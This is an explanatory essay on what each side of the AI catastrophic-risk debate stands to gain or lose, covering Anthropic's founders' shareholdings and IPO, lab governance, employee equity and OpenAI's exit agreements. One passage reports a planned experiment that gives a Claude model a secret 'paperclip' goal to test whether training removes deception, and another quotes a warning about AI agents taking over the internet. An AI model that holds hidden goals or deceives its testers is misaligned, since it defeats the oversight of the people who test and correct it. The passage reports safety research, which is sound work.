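# What each side of the AI risk debate stands to gain or lose

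## The dispute, the groups and what counts as a stake

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and lasting harm to humanity. Informed people disagree widely about how large it is. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Alexander (2026), reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes a community of researchers who think AI is negligibly likely to escape human control in the foreseeable future. No experiment can settle the matter in advance, and much of the public argument is now about who pays the people making it, who admires them, and what they would lose by changing their minds.

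### How the quarrel became public

The dispute reached a wide public in March 2023 through an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found (Fortune, 2023). The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. The letter drew 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, but no executive of a major AI company backed it.

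Critics immediately questioned the motives behind the letter. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argued that a ban on anything above GPT-4 would mainly bind OpenAI while other firms, many of which employed signatories, caught up. Musk was easy to accuse of such a motive. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, his foundation had given FLI about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the institute's largest listed donor. Soon after the letter came out, the press reported that he was backing a rival to ChatGPT.

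Academics who study the harms AI already does made another charge. They had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Writing for the DAIR Institute (2023), a research group on those harms, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations but rejected its premise, which they traced to "a dangerous ideology called longtermism", the view that people in the far future count morally as much as people alive today. They also called academics in the field "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". One of these critics, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities benefited FLI's supporters. By then she worked for Hugging Face, itself an AI company.

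In May 2023 the labs' own leaders joined in. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it; Meta's leaders did not. The statement proposed neither a pause nor a law, so it committed the lab heads to very little. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) cited the columnist Brian Merchant's view that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI was good marketing for an executive like Altman. It also reported the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's guess that the campaign might be tied to executives' requests for regulation. These suspicions make up the hype thesis, which holds that labs talk of catastrophe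 because it makes their products look powerful or brings rules that favour them. The claim about favourable rules is a claim of regulatory capture, in which an industry or firm shapes regulation to serve itself, for example by burdening its rivals.

A week later the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the same accusation in an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He borrowed the terms "Baptists" and "Bootleggers" from the prohibition of alcohol. As SiliconANGLE (2023) explained, his Baptists are the missionaries of a moral panic, and his Bootleggers are the people who take advantage of it. He accused some of the Baptists of self-interest too, describing them as paid to be doomers. A critic at Disconnect promptly pointed out that Andreessen's own firm had been among the biggest boosters of cryptocurrency before it turned to AI.

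Critics were still making the same charges in the autumn of 2026. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for ways to slow frontier development, critics replied that the executives wanted to lift their share prices. In November, on the eve of Anthropic's stock market listing, the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, accusing the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". The signatories include Tegmark, Rumman Chowdhury, who is known for her work on AI ethics, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Although they "disagree on almost everything", as the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Constantin (2026) in *Not a safe AI company*, they agreed on this charge about Anthropic's motives.

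### Four groups

Writers have divided the field in several ways. In *AI Risks* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Sanders sorted it into doomsayers, reformers and warriors, who speak of national competition. Bristow and colleagues start from the stereotype of two camps, "Ethics" and "Alignment", and spend most of their paper challenging it. These schemes all sort people mainly by opinion. A study of stakes has to sort them by position first and then look at their opinions, to find out whether people's positions shape their opinions.

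Four positions matter most. Executives and employees of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, draw salaries from AI and often own shares in it. Some of them warn of catastrophe while building it, and a few resign to warn more forcefully. Safety nonprofits, such as the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Center for AI Safety, work to reduce catastrophic risk and depend on donations. Much of the early money and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways to do the most good.

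Academic critics who work on AI ethics study harms such as discriminatory hiring software and badly paid data work, and many of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction that suits AI companies. Accelerationist investors think AI should develop faster and with few restraints, and they invest in firms that would profit if it did. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) calls Andreessen the best-known example and says he and his allies lavishly fund political committees that support pro-AI politicians.

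The groups overlap. Musk helped to found OpenAI, funded a safety nonprofit, signed the pause letter and then backed a competing lab. Mitchell is an ethics critic who works for an AI company. A lab employee may give shares to safety charities, and a venture firm that campaigns against AI rules may own part of a lab that calls for them. Knowing which group someone belongs to therefore gives only a first guess at what they stand to gain or lose.

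### Stakes and their direction

A stake is anything a person could gain or lose depending on which view of AI risk people believe. It can be money, standing or the success of a cause.

Anthropic's listing shows how large a financial stake can be. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* put the company's value at about $1.5 trillion, so a shift in investor sentiment that moved the price by one percent would make its shareholders about $15 billion richer or poorer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has a reputational stake. He has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, and he would look foolish if the danger turned out to be imaginary, regardless of his finances. People have an ideological stake when a cause they support could gain or lose. A campaigner against racist policing software may gain nothing personally if the campaign succeeds,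 and still have reason to mind when legislators spend the year on extinction.

Each stake puts upward or downward pressure on the level of catastrophic risk a person states. Yudkowsky's reputation creates upward pressure, while that of Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who has dismissed warnings of catastrophe for years, creates downward pressure. The direction is much harder to determine for lab shares. According to Bristow and colleagues, talk of extinction helps a company by suggesting that its technology is powerful, attracting recruits and investors, and drawing regulators' attention away from copyright and surveillance. But a government that took the talk seriously might forbid the company's next model.

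### Four routes from a stake to a stated view

Suppose Lena, a researcher who tests models for safety at a frontier lab, owns shares in the lab that she cannot sell yet. She tells a journalist that the chance of catastrophe is about 2 percent. Suppose too that owning the shares pushes her toward a low number, because alarmed regulators might halt her employer's work. An outsider sees only a shareholder giving a low number, but she could have arrived at it in at least four different ways.

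Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence unevenly and so sincerely reaching the conclusion one has reason to want. In this version of events, Lena believes her 2 percent estimate. She looks for flaws in the method when a paper reports that a model deceived its testers, but reads only the summary when a paper is reassuring. Her private estimate would match her public one, but it would have fallen after she received the shares, without new evidence to explain it. One could test this directly by giving her two studies with the same design and opposite results, and asking her to grade each design.

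Strategic speech is saying something other than what one believes, or staying silent, because doing so benefits the speaker. Here Lena thinks the risk is 15 percent but says it is 2 percent, or avoids an interview by claiming to be too busy. The sign of it is a gap between what she says in public and what she says in an anonymous survey, a private message or a bet. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* opens with the observation that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, so the center evidently thought silence was common.

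Outsiders often mistake something else for such a gap. Tegmark complained in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) that Anthropic's leaders warn in public about AI that improves itself while boasting to prospective investors that it is their competitive advantage. A person can believe both. If Tegmark is right about the facts, the warning conflicts with the business plan, which may be worse than a lie, but he has not shown that anyone misstated a belief.

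Selection occurs when people choose jobs and grants that suit the views they already hold, or when employers and funders choose them for such jobs and grants. Lena already thought 2 percent as a student and took the job with a clear conscience; a classmate who thought 30 percent went to a nonprofit. Each now has a stake that matches their view, although neither job changed that view. The evidence that matters here is the record of what people said before they had the stake. Alexander defends the lab heads by citing a 62-page discussion from October 2013, years before Anthropic existed, in which Amodei was already debating the danger of superintelligence. The discussion is good evidence that Amodei did not invent the worry to sell a product, but it cannot show that his company has had no effect on what he has said since. It also fits selection rather well, because someone who concludes early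 that AI will be immensely powerful has an obvious reason to build it.

The last route is filtering, in which funders or employers decide whose views the public hears. Lena's estimate of 2 percent may have nothing to do with her shares. Her two hundred colleagues hold views ranging from zero to 60 percent, and the press office sends the journalist to her. Filtering differs from selection because it affects which employees are heard, not who works there. Researchers could detect it by surveying the whole staff anonymously and comparing their answers with those of the few who appear in public, or by checking whose contracts ended. In a well-known case, according to Schneier and Sanders, Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, co-leader of its AI ethics team, for pointing out the risks of ever-larger language models. News outlets also filter, probably in the opposite direction, because frightening claims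 attract readers.

The routes can combine, and most of the tests need anonymity or inside access, which outsiders seldom have. Even a large body of public data may not show which routes are at work. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets, many of them from the weeks after an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that went viral. He sorted the attacks on safety advocates into nine types and found that accounts linked to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups did much to spread them. He also found that commentators with no known ties to the industry posted heavily. His data make an organised campaign plausible, but they would look roughly the same if people who sincerely dislike AI regulation had taken jobs with organisations that oppose it.

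### Pressure and truth

People who argue about motives tend to confuse three questions: which view a stake favors, how strongly it influences the person who holds it, and whether the resulting view is true. Someone who sells smoke alarms has an obvious stake in making people afraid of fire. How strongly that stake influences the seller depends on things a customer rarely knows, such as the size of the commission and how much the seller needs it. Neither the direction of the stake nor its strength affects whether the wiring in the customer's house is sound.

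A strong stake is a good reason to give the speaker's word less weight and examine their reasons more closely, but it isn't evidence for the opposite view. If every person who warned about AI were on a lab's payroll, their warnings might be worthless as testimony, but the risk would be the same. The strength of a stake also varies with the person. Two million dollars in shares could decide the course of an employee's life but would hardly matter to Musk. Strength probably varies with the subject too, because a modest pressure can influence an estimate more when evidence is thin and the estimate rests on judgement.

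### Statements against interest

A statement against interest is a claim that leaves its speaker worse off, and listeners often give it more weight for that reason. American courts admit some such statements second-hand, on the ground that a reasonable person would not have made them without believing them.

A warning can be stronger evidence when it costs the speaker money, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 in every 100 researchers in Lena's position would warn publicly and lose their shares if catastrophic risk were high, but only 2 would if it were low. A listener who initially thought high and low risk equally likely should, after hearing Lena's warning, put the probability of high risk at about 91 percent. Now suppose warnings earn promotion instead, so that 60 in 100 would give one if the risk were high and 40 if it were low. The same warning should then raise the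 listener's estimate to only 60 percent.

The first calculation assumes that researchers can tell, at least roughly, which world they are in. If 20 in 100 researchers would make the sacrifice in either world, Lena's warning leaves the listener's estimate at 50 percent, however much she gave up to make it. Her sacrifice is good evidence that she is sincere, but it is evidence about AI only to the extent that she knows something about it.

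Real cases are harder still, because a person's interests in money, standing and a cause can conflict. Alexander notes that Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, at a possible cost of $2 million in shares, and that Coxon probably gave up millions. Both men spoke against their financial interest, but Kokotajlo then started a nonprofit that warns about AI, and Coxon's resignation thread reached 173 million views by Johnston's count. Outsiders can't tell how much either man lost overall, because they don't know what the audience and the cause were worth to him.

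The signatures on the statement against Anthropic raise the same difficulty. Verdon, an accelerationist, endorsed a warning about AI escaping human control. That makes him what Bristow and colleagues call a "surprising validator", someone who publicly agrees with the other side, and his signature looks like a concession that hurt his standing with his followers. Igor Babuschkin, who also signed, co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.

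Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Judged by money alone, his warnings seem to go against his own interest. Schneier and Sanders see another interest, writing that Hinton and Bengio "appear deeply invested in the idea that there is no limit" to what their creations can do, which would make the warnings a kind of boast. But Bengio has also said that he regrets his life's work, which makes that explanation less likely.

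## Founders and executives of frontier labs

The heads of several frontier labs have publicly endorsed the claim that AI could cause human extinction, yet they continue to build it. They argue, roughly, that powerful AI is dangerous but will arrive whatever any one company decides, and that the world will be safer if careful people are in the lead when it does.

### The case for building it

Anthropic's founders have staked the most on this argument. All seven worked at OpenAI, and they say they left to build a company that put safety first. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* explained in 2023 why they thought such a company had to build advanced models rather than just write papers about them. For example, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger planned to give a version of Claude, the company's model, a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible,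 then test whether standard training methods would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, warned him that simple deception might disappear anyway because it is inefficient. Finding out required a model good enough to deceive people. Such models are expensive, so on this view safety research needs customers and investors.

Big Technology (2025) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes the company's size will also help him steer the rest of the industry. He told the interviewer that it makes him "really angry" when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down. His father died in 2006 of a rare illness that killed half its patients, and within four years a new treatment allowed doctors to cure 95 percent of cases. Amodei therefore has a personal, non-financial reason to want fast progress.

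In September 2026 he nevertheless asked the industry to slow down. He said an extra year or two, if researchers used it to make AI safer, "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

The executives' argument depends on three claims: that AI is dangerous, that rivals would build it anyway, and that their own company is the careful one. The first is awkward for people who sell AI, or at least could hurt them as well as help them. The second is very convenient, because if rivals would not build it, the careful course might be to stop. The third is very convenient too. If owning shares distorts an executive's judgement, it probably distorts those last two beliefs, and a critic who asks only whether the executive exaggerates the danger will miss this. The belief that AI is coming anyway is also partly self-fulfilling,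 since a lab that joins the race because others are racing gives them another reason to hurry.

### What Anthropic's founders own

Anthropic had to disclose its leaders' holdings in its S-1, the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator in October 2026. Its shares began trading on 19 November. Oreskovic (2026) noted in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that Anthropic was the first company that only makes frontier models to go public.

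According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Amodei held 240,637,980 shares before the offering and sold 3,378,378 of them. The other six founders each held nearly the same number and sold exactly as many as he did. At $83 a share, each founder received about $280 million before fees and tax for 1.4 percent of their shares. That cash makes them rich whatever happens to Anthropic, but they still have almost as much to gain or lose from its share price as they did before the sale.

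The seven founders have also made a non-binding pledge to give 80 percent of their Anthropic equity to charity, which KSL valued at $112 billion at the offer price. That implies their equity is worth $140 billion in total, or $20 billion each if they hold equal amounts. Each would give away $16 billion and keep $4 billion. A 10 percent fall in the share price would cost each founder $2 billion on paper, with $1.6 billion coming out of future gifts and $400 million out of what the founder planned to keep.

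Anthropic's shares soon moved by more than that. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reported a low of $73.85 on 25 November, 11 percent below the offer price, and a record of $122.18 on 3 December. At those prices, the 237,259,602 shares Amodei had left after the offering were worth the following amounts.

| Share price | Whole holding | Pledged (80%) | Kept (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
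| $73.85 (25 November) | $17.5 billion | $14.0 billion | $3.5 billion |
| $83.00 (offer price) | $19.7 billion | $15.8 billion | $3.9 billion |
| $122.18 (3 December) | $29.0 billion | $23.2 billion | $5.8 billion |

The table slightly overstates his wealth, because about one percent of the holding is stock units and options, and he has to pay to turn the options into shares. Forbes put his wealth much lower, at $14.1 billion at the offer price, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Prices Record $81.3 Billion IPO at $83 a Share*. Forbes may have marked down shares that he cannot sell yet or has promised away. His pay is small compared with either figure. He earned nearly $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock and options, and his holding gained more than $11 billion between 25 November and 3 December.

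The pledge cuts what each founder can spend privately by four fifths, provided the founders keep their word. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But even a founder who keeps the pledge gains from a higher share price, because it leaves more to give away. Someone with $16 billion to donate can decide which diseases get research money and which campaigns survive, and many people would want that power more than extra luxuries. A generous founder may even care more about the share price than a greedy one, since $4 billion is already more than anyone can easily spend, while a donor who wants to end malaria can always use another billion.

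Giving away shares doesn't always mean giving up their votes. Financial Express reports that Amodei can vote another 4.6 million shares that already belong to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that hold gifts while donors advise on where the money should go.

Executives who are not founders have smaller stakes, and the founders' pledge does not cover them. Krishna Rao, the finance chief, sold nothing in the offering. Nearly all of his 9.5 million shares are held as options, which lose value faster than shares when the price falls because the holder must still pay a fixed price to buy each share.

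### Who can overrule them

Ordinary investors can do little to push Anthropic's founders toward profit or any other goal. The seven founders are the members of Founder LLC, which holds one share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. They decide by majority how to cast its votes, so any four of them can outvote all other shareholders combined, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* adds that this power begins to lapse only when two or fewer founders or successors remain.

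Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a check on the company's founders. It holds one special share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes the trustees as financially disinterested, which sets them apart from almost everyone else with power over the company. They cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, directly and would have to work through the board.

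A close reading of the S-1 in the newsletter thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. If that is right, the disinterested trustees can stop the founders only when enough of the staff, many of them shareholders, agree.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form in which directors must balance shareholders' money against a stated public purpose. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated the difference with the sale of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth that refusing would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have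 weighed other things, but the law mostly permits this rather than requiring it. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the same outlet that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

Anthropic can already point to some sacrifices. According to The Straits Times, the company says in its filing that it has limited access to a model with strong hacking abilities and has chosen not to build image and video generators, so that it can spend its computing power on research and safety. The second example is weak because computing power is scarce, and a company that earns its money from business software might have skipped image generators anyway.

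All these arrangements shield the founders from other shareholders, but they don't remove the founders' own conflict of interest as large shareholders. One rule ties them more closely to the share price, because a founder who sells too many shares can lose their place in Founder LLC. A founder who sold their shares to end the conflict might therefore have to give up their say in how the company handles dangerous models, which, according to the careful-builder argument, they should keep.

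### OpenAI

Amodei holds equity in his company, but Sam Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he owned none in OpenAI. If equity were their only incentive, Altman would have been much freer than Amodei to slow his company down.

Events six months later suggest that he was not, and that other people's shares can constrain an executive as much as his own. OpenAI's directors, who had no duty to increase profits, dismissed Altman, saying he had lost their confidence. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, the dismissal threatened a valuation of more than $80 billion. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable equity, campaigned for his return. He was back in five days, and two of the three remaining directors who had voted against him resigned. Anthropic's investors and customers called its chief lawyer that weekend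 to ask whether the same could happen there, and he told them it could not. His answer presumably reassured them, but it is less reassuring for anyone who hopes that a board would remove a chief executive over safety.

OpenAI later changed its structure. *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) set out a plan in which OpenAI's original nonprofit would control a new public benefit corporation and own a stake in it worth more than $100 billion. Bret Taylor, the board chair, presented the stake as a way to build one of the best-funded charities in the world. The stake also gives the nonprofit a reason to want OpenAI to grow. If the nonprofit's directors blocked a model and OpenAI's value fell by 10 percent, the stake would lose at least $10 billion in value. Anthropic's trust does not have this incentive, because its special share carries no claim on profits.

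Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and another of its founders, asked himself in private notes from 2017 what it would take to bring him to a billion dollars. The notes became evidence in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Private notes are better evidence of a motive than what an executive tells a journalist, because they aren't written to impress anyone. The question shows that he wanted to be rich, but he was thinking about how to organise the company and who should run it, so it doesn't show whether that wish affected his view of catastrophic risk.

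OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing and aims to complete it by 2027, International Business Times Australia reports. Because the filing is confidential, the public cannot yet see a table of holdings like Anthropic's. Once OpenAI's prospectus is public, outsiders will be able to compare the shareholdings of the two companies' leaders.

### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which is part of Alphabet, a company that would be very valuable without it. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so DeepMind has no shares of its own, and the value of any stock he receives from his employer depends on search advertising as well as AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI accounts for a fifth of one company's value and all of another's, and a new law halves what AI is worth to both. Shares in the first would fall by 10 percent and shares in the second by 50 percent.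 Per dollar of stock, Hassabis therefore has less reason than Amodei to fear a strict law. He also has less power to act on his worries, because he does not control Alphabet's votes and its management could overrule or replace him.

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, and most of Meta's income comes from social media. Both protect him if he is wrong about AI, in either direction. Elon Musk is similarly protected at SpaceX, which makes rockets as well as frontier models. Its listing in June concentrated power in his hands, according to The Straits Times.

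Founder control can block shareholders who want more caution, though Anthropic's defenders tend to assume that it protects safety from greedy ones. For years Meta resisted activist shareholders who raised child safety at its annual meetings, and its founder had the votes to ignore them. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns on that subject. A company under founder control is as careful as the founders who control it, which at Anthropic means any four of seven people who each hold about $20 billion of its stock.

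### Being responsible, winning and being right

Lab heads also have reputations to protect. Amodei and Anthropic both want people to see them as responsible, and Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* observed that the company courts business customers by stressing safety. This pushes Amodei toward stating a high risk for AI in general, but he has reason to present his own models as well tested, because a responsible company is not supposed to sell something that might kill its customers. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic leans toward reassurance in its S-1, where it mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down the danger and tries to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

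A lab head who wants to be first has reason to say that AI will soon be enormously powerful and that his company is ahead. If powerful AI is also dangerous, his estimate of the risk may rise with his claims about its power. At the listing, Moran reports, Amodei said that the aim was to improve the industry "regardless of whether Anthropic is winning or losing at any given time". Yet according to thezvi, Anthropic claims in the S-1 that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses its AI to build better AI, the self-improvement that Tegmark complained about.

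Executives also want to be proved right. In September Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet. If this doesn't look possible by the autumn of 2027, critics will remind him of the warning, so he now has a reason to read ambiguous incidents as confirmation. That pressure is limited, because someone who warns of a disaster can always say that the warning helped to prevent it. Zuckerberg, whose company's leaders did not sign the 2023 extinction statement, gains credibility with every year that passes without a catastrophe.

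### Restraint and talk

Financial incentives should work most strongly against expensive restraint, such as stopping alone for a year while rivals continue, so a short delay is a poor test of them. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next large model at least six weeks late, in January, to strengthen security and alignment (making sure the model does what its makers intend). Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investment site, says that investors took the delay as a sign of strength, but it also reports two other pieces of good news that day, the shares' admission to major world indexes and an analyst's forecast of strong growth. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026) classed the delay as neutral news. At most, the episode shows that investors will tolerate a six-week delay.

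A founder who cares only about doing good could roughly weigh a longer stop by comparing the lives it might save with the lives the lost donations would have saved. Suppose that stopping for a year would cut Anthropic's share price by 30 percent and destroy about $34 billion of the $112 billion pledge. If a good charity can save a life for $5,000, that money would have saved about 6.7 million people. With about eight billion people in the world, the stop would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.08 of a percentage point. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could reduce the risk greatly, which must mean by far more than 0.08 of a point.

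So by his own stated beliefs, no plausible loss of money could justify refusing a delay that worked. The decision then depends on whether a delay by one company would work or rivals would take its place. Anthropic believes rivals would. According to thezvi, it tells investors that it will let outside evaluators in on its own, but that the rest of its proposals for slowing down have to apply across the industry. Its belief about rivals may well be correct, but it is also the belief that best protects the founders' shares, and a small shift in it is enough to change the decision. A founder should stop if they think stopping alone would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points, but carry on if they think it would lower the risk by only 0.05, and no outsider could prove either estimate wrong.

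Founders give up much less by talking about AI risk than by delaying their work for a year, and their shares could give them a reason to either overstate or understate the risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, could put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent or at 1 percent in every interview and still vote against Anthropic stopping development while its competitors continue.

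## Employees of frontier labs

Employees of a frontier lab cannot halt its work. They can speak in public, sign letters, complain to a manager or a regulator, or leave. What they would lose by taking each of these steps depends on their shares, contracts and colleagues.

### Shares that staff cannot quickly sell

Labs pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees come to own them in instalments, commonly over four years. Suppose Lena, the invented safety researcher, received a grant of 40,000 Anthropic shares two years ago and now owns half of them. If she resigned or was dismissed today, she would lose the other half, worth $1.66 million at the offer price of $83 a share. She would keep the 20,000 shares she already owns, but they would lose value if the share price fell, whether or not she still worked there.

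Staff at a private lab can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges it. In a buyback the company buys the shares, and in a tender offer outside investors often do. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* described a 2025 buyback in which people with at least two years' service could sell up to 20 percent of their shares, capped at $2 million each, at a price that valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. In February 2026 the company opened a tender offer of up to $6 billion, soon after investors had valued it at $380 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* OpenAI's programmes have been larger, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026) noted.

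Anyone who sold in 2025 missed most of the gain. Anthropic's total value rose about 24-fold between that buyback and the listing, although each share rose by less because the company issued new ones. By early 2026, Transformer reported, buyers were struggling to find staff willing to sell, and many employees seemed to think the company was worth more than $380 billion. Such sales leave the largest stakes with people who expect AI to transform the economy, because those who doubt it take the cash. But keeping the shares is little evidence of what someone thinks about catastrophic risk. A person who expects AI either to make Anthropic enormously valuable or to kill everyone still has a reason to keep them, since having sold would hardly matter in the second case.

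Staff can sell their shares only in stages after the listing. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, employees could sell 10 percent on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after the first quarterly results, early in 2027. To sell the rest, most employees need a 10b5-1 plan, a written instruction that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. They can set one up only in a five-day window around quarterly results, and many must then wait 60 days, twice the US regulator's minimum. Many employees therefore cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reported that most of the founders' shares stay locked longer, until the results for the third quarter of 2027 or a year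 after the prospectus, whichever comes first, but that the founders may transfer up to 29 percent from about May.

Companies usually reserve such trading plans for senior executives. Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises Anthropic employees, said that extending them to everyone could make it easier for executives to discuss sensitive information with staff. If she is right, employees will hear more bad news while their wealth still depends on the share price. Once Lena had found a dangerous flaw in a model, insider trading law would stop her from selling shares on that knowledge. But without the lock-up, she might have sold most of her shares months earlier to buy a house, and would then have had less to lose by making the flaw public.

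### Giving it all away

Many Anthropic employees have pledged shares to charity. The company adds three shares for every one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for every one pledged by newer staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the match would add about $53 billion, or $2.30 for each dollar. If both estimates are right, roughly two thirds of the pledged stock comes from people who get the three-to-one match.

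Suppose Lena gets that match and plans to give away all 20,000 of her vested shares. Her charities would receive 80,000 shares, worth $6.64 million at the offer price. When the price fell to $73.85 in late November, the planned gift lost $732,000 in value, while a colleague who planned to keep all 20,000 of his shares lost $183,000 on paper. A change in the share price affects her charities four times as much as it affects him, so if she cares about the charities as much as he cares about his money, she has the stronger reason to want Anthropic to do well. She can't escape the conflict by giving the shares away immediately, because the lock-up covers gifts as well as sales.

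Still, the share price gives Lena little reason to keep quiet, because one employee's warning rarely changes what a lab is worth. Suppose hers had one chance in a thousand of causing a halt that cut the price by 30 percent. Her expected loss would be about $500 if she planned to keep her shares and about $2,000 if she planned to give them away. If the warning also had a one in twenty chance of getting her dismissed, her expected loss from unvested shares alone would be $83,000. Anyone calculating whether to speak should therefore worry far more about the employer's reaction than about the share price. If the share price distorts what employees say, it probably does so through motivated reasoning rather than calculation, since Lena would like her shares to be valuable and the work behind them to be safe.

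### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024 OpenAI used staff shares to discourage criticism directly. In May of that year Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose their vested equity, which was pay they had already earned. Company documents that Vox published a few days later showed that OpenAI could also exclude former staff from tender offers, leaving them with shares they had almost no way to sell.

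Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. He refused to sign its exit agreement, although he said the shares at stake made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Because he had not signed, he could talk about the terms, which former colleagues who had signed could not safely do.

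OpenAI backed down within a week of the first report. Sam Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the clause embarrassed him, and that he had not known about it. Vox then reported that his signature was on the 2023 corporate documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. The company released former employees from their promises, except where the promise was mutual, and said it would drop the clause from its standard exit papers. Kokotajlo could not have counted on any of this when he refused, so the reversal does not weaken his refusal as evidence of sincerity.

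The agreements also mean that the earlier silence of people who had left OpenAI was weak evidence that they had seen nothing alarming, because OpenAI could punish them for speaking out. Outsiders could reasonably have found that silence reassuring at the time. The agreements do not show that those people had anything alarming to report, since a company can also want to prevent criticism of its managers or products.

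In June 2024 thirteen current and former lab employees, including Kokotajlo, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report crimes, but many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked the labs to stop enforcing promises not to criticise a company over risk, to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked labs not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and all four who still worked there signed anonymously.

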